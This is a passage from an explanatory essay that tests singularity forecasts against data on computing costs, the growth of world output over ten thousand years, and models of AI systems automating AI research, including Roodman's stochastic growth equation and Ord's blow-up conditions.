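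If a dollar buys ten times as much computing every five years, an error of a factor of 4.6 means a delay of only about three years. Errors for computing are probably larger than average, because it changes faster than most technologies, but random scatter alone is unlikely to move the 2045 date by half a century.

A wrong growth rate could throw off a long forecast. Farmer and the economist François Lafond later modelled costs as a random walk with drift, in which costs fall at a steady average rate and each year's shock has a permanent effect. The shocks partly cancel out, but an error in the average rate builds up in proportion to the length of the forecast, so it becomes the main source of error in long forecasts. Someone who expects a tenfold gain every four years, when it actually takes five, will be wrong by a factor of ten after twenty years and a hundred after forty.

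One reason to expect the rate to fall is that chip research has become less productive. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found the eighteenfold drop in productivity that Thorstad cites, which means the research effort needed to maintain Moore's law doubled about every ten years.

This is a problem for Kurzweil's model, in which growing resources turn an exponential into a double exponential. In the chip industry, growing resources only kept the exponential from slowing down. Progress would therefore slow as soon as companies stopped adding researchers, and they can't multiply their staff by eighteen every four decades forever. Factory costs pose a similar problem. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a chip plant doubles every three years. At that rate, a $5 billion plant would cost about $5 trillion thirty years later. AI systems that do chip research could relieve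 the shortage of researchers, but the forecast would then depend on AI rather than on the historical trend.

### Computing per dollar since Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil's formula was fairly accurate up to 2014. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes data from Muehlhauser and Rieber in which the computing power that a dollar buys grew by a factor of 10^14.2 between 1940 and 2014, while the formula gives 10^14.4. For 2000 to 2014, the data show a factor of 10^3.5, or tenfold every four years, and the formula gives 10^3.8. Growth in those years was a little slower than predicted but faster than the average since 1940, which was tenfold every five years.

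The level of computing power was further off. In 2014, $1,000 bought about 6 × 10¹¹ instructions per second. If an instruction counts as one calculation, that was about 16,000 times too little to match a human brain, with nine years to go until 2023. If the computing power that $1,000 buys grew tenfold every four years, it would match a brain around 2031. If it grew tenfold every five years, it would do so around 2035.

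In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil also said that a dollar bought a billion times more computation than when he was a student in the 1960s, and he predicted another billionfold gain in the next 25 years, by 2034. If computation per dollar grew tenfold every four years, it would increase by a factor of only about two million in that time.

Graphics chips, which now do most of the computing for AI, provide a more recent check. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, its top consumer graphics card, in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. It performs about 105 trillion standard (32-bit) calculations a second, so $1,000 buys roughly 5 × 10¹³ a second, or one two-hundredth of Kurzweil's figure for a brain. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 closes only a small part of the gap. The card's predecessor, the RTX 4090, cost $1,599 in 2022 and performed about 83 trillion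 calculations a second, almost the same number per dollar.

Two cards are weak evidence for a trend, and AI programs can often use less precise numbers. On Nvidia's measure of AI performance, the newer card comes within a factor of six of 10¹⁶ and does about twice as much per dollar as the older one. That gain came largely from halving the precision, since the newer card's rating is for 4-bit numbers and the older one's is for 8-bit numbers. Engineers can halve the precision only twice more before they reach a single bit.

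## World output over ten thousand years: one accelerating curve or a few steps

Cheap computing would transform the world only if it speeded up things other than computing. The broadest measure of that is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assembled estimates that start in 10,000 BCE with four million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars. These are the average doubling times in his series:

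| Period | Output at the end (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 2 | 14,900 |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 78 | 950 |
| 1–1500 | 274 | 830 |
| 1500–1820 | 741 | 220 |
| 1820–1913 | 2,767 | 49 |
| 1913–1950 | 5,318 | 39 |
| 1950–1973 | 16,009 | 14 |
| 1973–2019 | 73,640 | 21 |

World output grows far faster now than it did in ancient times. Economists disagree about whether growth sped up continuously, through one process, or in a few jumps with steady growth in between. A continuous process of this kind leads to a blow-up date, when output becomes infinite. If there were only jumps, output stays finite, and a forecaster has to work out when the next jump will come and how large it will be.

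### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the continuous reading a theory in 1993. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but everyone can use the idea of a plough. A larger population has more ideas each year, and each idea can make everybody more productive. Kremer's argument runs as follows:

1. The growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people.
2. The amount of land is fixed, so at any level of technology only a certain number of people can live on it. Better technology raises that number, and the population grows until incomes are back at subsistence.
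3. The growth rate of the population is therefore proportional to the growth rate of technology, and so to the population itself.

This is the growth equation with φ equal to 2, and its solution is a hyperbola. Kremer derived the dependence of growth on the number of people, which von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed. He then estimated the relationship from population figures going back a million years. Roodman reports two of Kremer's estimates of φ, 2.0 and 2.2.

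Kremer also tested his theory without relying on ancient population figures. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. By about 1500, the largest of these regions had the most advanced technology and the smallest had the simplest, as his theory predicts. But there are only a few regions to compare, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

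Roodman's plain-language companion piece, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), gives a numerical example of the same mechanism. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, each unit of output adds one unit to every input. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. In the next generation every input grows from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. One more generation takes it to 1,764. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have gone from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

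In Robert Solow's standard growth model from the 1950s, growth does not explode because technology and labor grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Solow left others to explain what sets those rates. Roodman argues that steady growth is therefore an assumption of the model, not a finding. Over thousands of years, it is hard to believe that a society's wealth has no effect on how much it invents.

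Bellina and colleagues also fit hyperbolas to population and output. In their fit, population is proportional to one over the time left before the curve becomes infinite, and output since 700 CE is proportional to one over the square of the time left. Output has the larger exponent because both the number of people and output per person have grown.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of steps. His paper *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* covers two million years and describes output as a combination of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry. A sum of exponentials illustrates how such a combination can produce a jump in the growth rate. A part of the economy that starts tiny but grows quickly makes no visible difference for a long time, then overtakes the rest within a few of its own doublings. After that, the whole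 economy grows at the faster rate.

In the fit described earlier, the doubling time fell from 224,000 years to 909 years and then to 6.3 years. Growth became 246 times faster at the first transition and 144 times faster at the second. A third jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. Hanson concludes that history "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time of days.

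The 6.3-year doubling time is doubtful because it implies growth of almost 12% a year, and the world economy has never come close to that, even in the boom after 1950. Hanson's curve treats industry as still taking over from farming, implying that growth had yet to reach full speed when he wrote. But output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. If the industrial doubling time is 19 years, a jump as large as either of the previous two would lead to a doubling time of four to seven weeks.

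Hanson's own forecast changed by more than that. In June 1998, he wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list, that the economy was doubling every 15 years and might switch within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. A four-year doubling time requires growth of 19% a year, which several countries have come close to for a year or two.

The timing is just as uncertain. Hanson found that output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode before the next began. If the industrial mode began in 1820 and ends when output has grown 300-fold, further growth of 3.5% a year would end it around 2050. With a start date of 1700, it would end around 2033. With a start date of 1820 and 500-fold growth, it would end around 2066.

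Even a doubling time of nine days would be a singularity only in the loose sense, and growth at that pace could not last long. If the next mode also ends after output has grown a few hundred times, it will last only about eight doublings, or roughly four months at 16 days each. If every mode were followed by another a hundred times faster, each would last about a hundredth as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into a finite time. Roodman points out that such a cascade would be a singularity in the strict sense.

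Hanson predicts one more step, not a cascade. His conclusion, which *A note on historical economic growth* quotes, depends on history being a series of exponential modes and on the next transition resembling earlier ones. There have been only two transitions, which is very little evidence for estimating the size or date of the next jump.

### Roodman's curve with random shocks

Roodman wanted to fit the continuous curve while allowing for luck. In one history somebody invents the wheel a thousand years early, and in another a plague delays everything. His equation for output, Y, is

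dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here dY is the change in output over a very short time, dt. The first term is growth from reinvestment, where s sets its overall size and B determines how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. The second term, in which δ is negative, is steady decay, such as the loss of knowledge that people forget. The third adds random shocks, where dW is a random step up or down and σ sets the size of the shocks. Their effects persist because a lucky century leaves a larger economy, which then grows faster.

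Without decay and shocks, this reduces to the growth equation, with φ equal to 1 + B. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each time output doubles, its growth rate rises by almost half. He estimates B from the changes between successive data points, so unlike someone drawing a log-log plot, he doesn't have to choose a blow-up date first.

He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible. Instead, starting from the output of 2019, the fitted equation puts the chance of never reaching infinity at about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median blow-up date depends on the data he uses:

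| Data | Median blow-up date |
|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2047 |

Roodman mildly prefers the last version, because yearly figures include short booms and recessions, and because he thinks economic history before language may have followed different rules. His 95% range for the median is 2031 to 2063, which covers only the uncertainty in fitting the equation. Random shocks add a separate spread. With his preferred estimates held fixed, output reaches infinity between about 2039 and 2059 in nine out of ten simulations. Neither range accounts for the chance that the equation stops applying, so the figure of 1 in 10⁶⁹ is almost no guide to the real world.

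The predicted output becomes implausible well before these dates, while it is still finite. On the smooth version of the curve that ends in 2047, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, ten times its level in 2007. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, notes that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043. Standard forecasts are about 3% or less.

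In 2001, Johansen and Sornette had fitted population and economic data and got a similar date for the singularity, 2052, give or take ten years. They did not expect anything to become infinite. Roodman quotes them as writing that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime." They thought the transition had already begun, because population growth had peaked around 1970.

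Roodman agrees that something the equation omits must become important before the blow-up date. It could be the time people take to adopt inventions, or the limits of natural resources. When he adds natural resources to a simulated economy, they bring the take-off forward by about a thousand years, but the booming economy then uses them up and output collapses. The simulation is a poor forecast because the people in it never change their behaviour in response, but it shows that a model can accelerate like the historical record without ending in infinite output.

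### How much of the early record is guesswork

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, objects that much of the early data is close to invention. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020), he argues that scholars often filled gaps in the population record with their own assumptions about how populations grow. A curve fitted to such figures may only reflect those assumptions.

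The way Roodman built his series supports this. He sets income at $400 a person in 10,000 BCE, and for most dates before 1500 he fills in income by assuming that it rose and fell with population. The early output figures are therefore derived mostly from population. The method makes income per person fall between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised average incomes in Europe.

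The population figures are not much firmer. Hanson wanted to improve on "forty year old speculations" about the time before 10,000 BCE, so he used newer estimates. Roodman checked one of these, a world population of half a million in the distant past, and found that its own assumptions about land area and density imply nearly ten million.

A modest error in one population estimate can remove the acceleration from a long stretch of history. In Roodman's series, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, and about every 1,080 years from then until 1500. If 250 million people were alive in 1 CE instead of 168 million, the doubling times would be roughly 1,680 and 1,850 years, and growth would slow down slightly. That higher figure is within the error range of plus or minus 75% that Roodman takes from a climate-modelling database for that date.

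Even at face value, the series does not show a smooth acceleration. Output doubled about every 950 years from 5000 BCE to 1 CE and every 830 years from 1 CE to 1500, so the growth rate was nearly constant. Under Roodman's fitted equation, the doubling time should have fallen from about 430 years in 1 CE to about 215 in 1500. Hanson's account of steady growth during the farming era fits this period better.

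Hanson's steps fit the record less well after 1500. Doubling times fell from 830 years to 220, then to 49, 39 and 14, over more than four centuries. The gradual spread of industry from one country to another may explain why the change was slow, but a continuous acceleration would look much the same. Neither account therefore fits the whole record well. Garfinkel's doubts count against both, because Hanson's estimates for hunters and farmers come from the same sort of data.

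Roodman tested his result by lowering all the output figures, changing the earliest ones most, and then by raising them in the same way. The median date moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively, which shows that it is insensitive to errors that are all in the same direction. The test doesn't rule out the kind of error in the example above, where one wrong figure makes growth look too slow before it and too fast after it.

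In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman conceded that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may add little to a verbal debate. But he warned against fitting a curve and attributing every departure from it to error. If errors of any kind are allowed, he wrote, every curve fits, including the Manhattan skyline. His equation specifies how large the shocks should be and requires them to be independent, so it can be tested against the data. It fails the test of independence because the departures from the curve come in long runs.

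### Too fast, then too slow

The longest of these runs are recent, so guesswork about ancient populations can't explain them. When Roodman fitted the equation only to data before each date, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predicted range, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Since 1990, output has been consistently low relative to the predictions. The next table compares actual growth in each period with the rate his preferred equation gives for an economy of that period's starting size.

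| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.0% |

Growth after the Second World War was more than twice the rate the equation gives. It fell below that rate in the 1980s, and the gap has widened since, because growth in the equation speeds up as the economy expands. For 2019 the equation gives about 7%, but output grew by 2.9%. Apart from the pandemic slump and rebound, growth has stayed near 3% since.

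The blow-up date has also moved later. When Roodman used his preferred series only up to 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047. An older output series by the economist Brad De Long, also ending in 2000, gave 2022. If growth continues at about 3%, future fits will probably give even later dates.

Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. In his series, world output did not grow between 200 and 500 CE. Compared with those three centuries, a few slow decades could be a pause. But in a model where growth depends on the size of the economy, doublings are a fairer measure than years. By that measure, the recent slowdown is a large part of the record, because output grew almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019, nearly as much as it had between 1 CE and 1820.

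He also argues that economists have no good theory of why growth should stay constant. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. The most natural explanation for this is a steadily growing population, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. The lack of a theory is a fair reason not to assume that steady growth will last forever, but it doesn't justify preferring an equation that has been wrong in the same direction for forty years.

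### When output no longer produces people

The slowdown fits Kremer's theory if extra output no longer leads to more children. As the history of the 1960 population equation showed, that link ended in richer societies. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* observes that an economy could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without a radical change in fertility, but adds that machine intelligence might change this if it can substitute for human labor.

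Roodman's formulas show how much this link matters when ideas are getting harder to find. In them, the amount of new technology that a research dollar buys is proportional to the level of technology raised to some power. If the power is −3, every doubling of technology cuts what a dollar buys to an eighth. Roodman gets a power of roughly −3 when he applies the methods of Bloom and colleagues to American data from 1930 to 2015.

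In his example economy, growth still tends to explode with a power as low as −9. Research gets much harder, but extra output pays for more of everything that research and production need, including people. If the population grows at a fixed rate, whatever the output, the limit moves to about −1.6, so a power of −3 is compatible with steady growth. If output could buy machines that do people's work, the economy could again produce labor, and the limit would return to about −9.

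These limits depend on the shares he assigns to labor, capital and skills, and he chose some of the numbers only for illustration. The example still makes a strong case that automated labor could restore the feedback loop even if ideas keep getting harder to find, though it doesn't show how fast the loop would run.

### Nordhaus and the share of computers

William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a change in economic statistics. In a 2015 study of whether an economic singularity is approaching, he asked how easily computers and information can substitute for other inputs, such as workers and buildings. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the price of computing falls by 1% relative to other inputs, and firms respond by using 2% more computing relative to those inputs, the elasticity is 2.

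The critical value is 1. The next table shows an economy in which computing at first receives 5% of all income. The amount of computing then grows while every other input stays the same.

| Amount of computing | Output (elasticity 2) | Computing's share of income (elasticity 2) | Output (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 34% | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 84% | 1.05 |
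| 1,000,000 | 2,600 | 98% | 1.05 |

With an elasticity of 2, computing gradually comes to account for nearly all of the economy, and output eventually grows as fast as computing. With an elasticity of 0.5, the scarce inputs limit output, and even a million times as much computing raises it by only 5%. This is Thorstad's bottleneck objection to an intelligence explosion, applied to the whole economy.

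Even the favourable case need not lead to a strict singularity. If computing becomes cheaper at a steady rate and firms keep spending a fixed share of output on it, the result is a double exponential, like Kurzweil's, which stays finite at every date. A strict singularity would require the price of computing to fall faster as the economy grew.

Nordhaus tests for signs that should appear before a singularity, such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income for capital. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, writes that the results tend to show that the singularity is not near. He adds that Nordhaus counts any large acceleration as a singularity, whether growth stays finite or becomes infinite. The tests therefore also apply to the looser claim that growth will accelerate greatly but stay finite, which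 makes a negative result more informative.

The history of computer prices supports the same conclusion. Computing power per dollar rose by a factor of more than a hundred trillion between 1940 and 2014. With an elasticity of 2, spending on computing relative to everything else would have risen by the same factor, so an industry with sales of one dollar in 1940 would now make up most of the world economy. In fact, the world spends a few percent of its income on computing, so the elasticity may have been slightly above 1 but was nowhere near 2.

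This evidence comes mostly from computers that calculated, stored records and sent messages while people did the rest of the work. A system that can do a whole job is a much closer substitute for a worker, so AI could raise the elasticity and make the past value a poor guide. If that happens, income shares should show it early. In the example, computing already receives a third of all income by the time output has doubled. A rise in capital's share would be weaker evidence, because higher rents or weak competition between companies can also cause it.

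## Models in which AI improves AI

AI systems that can do whole jobs could also do the jobs of the people who build AI. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) models this loop with equations. The price of computing was halving about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that the halving time depended on the number of computer scientists, so that with twice as many, the price would halve every two years. Once machines can do computer science, people can buy more of them, and the machines' work makes the next ones cheaper. The first such machine may be expensive to train, but copying its memory into a second one costs very little.

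His model has two equations:

- c′ = R·x
- x′ = a·c·x

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the amount of computing a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial computer scientists, and a is 0.1733, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1.

For any positive R, c becomes infinite on a finite date. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, and c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21 and a half.

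Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 forty years later. If 10,000 such machines match the human community, and people spend $10 million a year on them, R is 0.1 and the infinity point falls in 2036. This date assumes that someone has written the software by then, and he thought the necessary theory could take anywhere from one to fifty years. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold, not literally to infinity, and compared the effect to relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power and computers all arriving in a single year. By his equations, the community reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the infinity point and a hundred times six weeks before it.

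Ord gives a simpler version, in which machines do all the research. This is the speed explosion that Chalmers described, in which the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes half a year, and so on, so that all of them are finished within four years. Yudkowsky made this argument on a mailing list in 1996. Hanson replied that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no good reason to think every doubling would take the same amount of working time.

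Chip research did get harder, but not by enough to stop this loop. The effort needed to sustain Moore's law doubled about every ten years, or roughly every five doublings of the chips, so each doubling took about 15% more work than the last. With that correction, the second doubling takes 1.15 years instead of one, and the whole infinite series takes 4.7 years instead of four. However, the calculation covers only research. Companies also have to build and equip factories for new kinds of chips, and faster thinking by engineers doesn't speed up physical steps such as setting concrete.

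### How weak the loop can be

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the point at which the infinity in computer speed disappears. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed grows as a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in a finite time.

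Moravec soon decided that this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of building on it. His weaker assumption was that the power of each computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge. The world's computing power then grows as the square of knowledge, which is still enough for it to reach infinity in a finite time. If computing power is only proportional to knowledge, as in Kurzweil's model, growth is exponential.

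Hanson (1999) quotes a message in which Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, objected to this reasoning. Finney thought it unlikely that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people would waste some of their work. Economists already had an equation that included both effects.

### From diminishing returns to a single exponent

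Recent models of AI research usually come down to the growth equation again, now with A for the ability of AI systems and r for the exponent:

A′ = k·A^r

As before, A blows up only if the exponent r is above 1. If A starts at 1, this happens after 1/(k(r − 1)) years. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised at how little it takes to produce a blow-up.

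The next table uses k = 0.5 a year for three exponents:

| Years | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 | 9 |
| 8 | 3,125 | 55 | 29 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 90 | 41 |
| 10 | infinite | 148 | 58 |

After two years the highest figure is only 18% above the lowest, a difference that would be hard to detect in measurements of AI progress. After nine years the highest is more than two thousand times the lowest.

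To work out r, modellers start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

A′ = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 62%. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers improve A at half the original percentage rate once A has quadrupled.

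With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, technology grows more slowly than an exponential. Jones argued that technology had grown exponentially because the number of researchers had also grown exponentially.

AI changes what determines L. Let A stand for efficiency, the amount of research work that AI systems do with a given amount of computing power, or "compute". If AI systems do all the research, the labor available is compute times efficiency, L = C·A, and Jones's equation becomes:

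A′ = δ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is the power law with r = 1 + λ − β, which leads to a blow-up if λ is larger than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies its output by 2^λ, but it also makes the next percentage gain 2^β times harder. With β at 0.5, the extra workers outweigh the extra difficulty if λ is 0.7 (r = 1.2) but not if λ is 0.4 (r = 0.9).

Solomonoff would have put λ above 1. In an afterthought to his essay, he argued that a machine n times as large would be more than n times as productive, because its parts could share everything they knew, whereas human scientists have to talk to one another. That was a guess, but λ is usually put below 1 because human researchers duplicate one another's work, and AI researchers might not duplicate as much.

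A feedback loop too weak to cause an explosion can still speed up progress substantially. Suppose λ is 0.4, β is 0.5 and companies' compute grows at a steady rate. Efficiency then eventually grows four times as fast as compute. If people did the research instead, and their number grew at that same rate, efficiency would grow only 0.8 times as fast as their number, so the loop makes progress five times faster.

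### More researchers or better ones

In this model, AI systems only have to do the same work with less compute, and need not become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labor explosion. He regards it as a lower limit on what could happen, since the AI systems doing the research could also work on making their successors smarter, and presumably would when that brought greater gains. But he adds that this leaves the intelligence explosion itself unmodeled.

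*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues against counting only the quantity of research labor, because this would implausibly imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency on the tasks it already does.

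Capability matters because the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go, which is Thorstad's bottleneck. If AI goes from doing 90% of the work to 99%, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold, whereas extra efficiency cannot raise that limit.

The last tasks may be the hardest to automate. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord said that writing code may not be what limits AI research. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new designs. He thought AI systems had not yet shown that they could do these things. Much of their recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Without such a check, even unlimited compute might not make a system better than people.

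### What the returns to research have been

Whether λ is larger than β is an empirical question. Researchers often study the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research. A ratio above 1 is equivalent to an r above 1. If research effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson based their 2025 analysis of AI software on a ratio of this kind, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses one to state its conditions for an explosion.

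Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated the returns for five kinds of software. The ranges below are 90% intervals, and the figure for chess is a single estimate:

| Software | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 0.825 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error (experience needed) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
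| SAT solvers, which test whether logical conditions can all be true together | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan within given limits | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Chess has the best data, and its estimate is below 1. Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The other three intervals include values on both sides of 1, so they are consistent with both a loop that explodes and one that fizzles out.

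These intervals are even wider than they look. If λ is 1 and k is 0.5 a year, as in the earlier table, efficiency grows less than fivefold in nine years at the low end of the interval for reinforcement learning, but becomes infinite in under three years at the high end.

Erdil and colleagues also warn about the shortcut of dividing one growth rate by the other, which overestimates the returns for chess, probably by a lot. The shortcut is the easiest method to apply to AI, where long records of research effort are scarce, and the same error there would make an explosion look more likely than it is. They add that using the wrong measure of input or output undermines everything that follows.

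Even an accurate ratio would not determine how fast the loop runs. A ratio of 1.2 could come from a λ of 1 and a β of 0.83, or from a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.42. With k at 0.5, the blow-up comes after 12 years in the first case and 24 in the second. All five estimates are also for software that people improved, at a time when research teams grew by hiring.

### Compute for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas, because finding out whether a new training method works requires training some models with it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limited compute for experiments and limited training data among the things that could slow the loop of AI improving AI. The standard model leaves both out because its only input is labor.

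How much the omission matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, the number that Nordhaus used to study computers in the wider economy. Suppose that research labor and experiments start out equally important. Labor then grows while compute for experiments stays fixed:

| Research labor | Speed of research (elasticity 0.5) | Speed of research (elasticity 1) | Speed of research (elasticity 2) |
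|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, adding AI researchers can at most double the speed of research, and the loop stalls almost immediately. An elasticity of 1 has the same effect as halving λ, which may or may not bring it below β. With an elasticity of 2, the fixed supply of experiments hardly limits research.

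Those who expect a bottleneck argue that AI researchers have more ideas than they have compute to test. The main counterargument is that efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method trains the same model with a hundredth of the compute, the same chips can run a hundred times as many experiments of that size. Labor and experiments then grow by the same factor, and research goes a hundred times faster at every elasticity in the table. Better researchers might also learn more from each experiment and waste fewer of them.

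This works only if small experiments predict how large systems will behave. If a method has to be tried at the scale of the largest current model, and companies use every gain in efficiency to train a larger one, the number of such trials never rises, however clever the researchers become. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well small tests predict big results. Past practice may be a poor guide, because human researchers have never had thousands of times as much labor as they have now.

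Spending more on compute and data could also ease the constraint. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) extends its model to include a feedback loop through the wider economy, in which extra output pays for both. Each cycle of that loop would take years because it depends on chip plants and power stations, while a cycle confined to software might take months.

### Faster than exponential without a blow-up

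The same paper distinguishes two outcomes that writers often confuse. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. It uses "intelligence explosion" only for ability that becomes infinite in finite time, a stricter meaning than Good's.

In the power-law model, growth that is faster than exponential always leads to a blow-up, because both begin as soon as r passes 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord's paper of August 2026, shows that this is a quirk of the formula. He replaces A^r with any function of A:

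A′ = f(A)

Since f(A) is the speed at which A is rising, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the blow-up:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

There is a strict singularity, meaning that A becomes infinite in a finite time, if and only if the sum is finite and f(A) never falls to zero as A grows. This is Ord's blow-up condition.

Some functions make growth faster than exponential but still fail the condition. The simplest is A·log(A), which produces a double exponential. Moravec found practically the same function in 2003, and noticed that squaring the logarithm makes growth reach infinity in finite time. In an exchange with Moravec and Vinge that year, Kurzweil preferred the version without an infinity. Sandberg reports Kurzweil's argument that a network's value to each person grows only as the logarithm of the number of people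 it serves, so its total value grows as that number times its logarithm. Ord suggests that AI researchers might be similar, if each one benefits a little from having more colleagues.

A curve can grow very fast without becoming infinite at a finite time. With the same starting point and starting speed as in the earlier table, the equation A′ = 0.5·A·(1 + log A) gives 5.6 after two years and about 10³⁸ after nine. The hyperbola reaches 100,000 after nine years and becomes infinite after ten.

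### Why the rounds must keep getting shorter

Growth equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Audio feedback also grows in rounds. When a microphone picks up a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, which hardly anyone notices. A round of AI improvement can take months or years. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term that biologists use for populations and physicists for nuclear chain reactions.

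Let Aₙ be the ability of AI after n rounds, and Tₙ the time that round n takes. Ord proves that ability becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- the times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ and so on add up to a finite total
- Aₙ would eventually pass every finite level if the rounds went on forever

As in the discrete version of the milestone model, A is finite after any finite number of rounds. For A to become infinite by a certain date, infinitely many rounds must therefore take place before then, and their total gain must be unlimited.

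Far exceeding one condition does not make up for failing to meet the other. Ord gives two extreme cases. In the first, round n takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, all in a little over two months. But A never becomes infinite, because the times 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have no finite total. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. A takes more than 12,000 rounds to gain 10 points, but the times have a finite total, and A becomes infinite after about eight years and five months.

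Whether the curve becomes vertical depends almost entirely on how fast the rounds of improvement get shorter, and very little on how much each round achieves. Doubling times can fall towards zero without the curve becoming vertical. If every round takes six months and squares A, for example, A doubles faster and faster but is still finite on every date.

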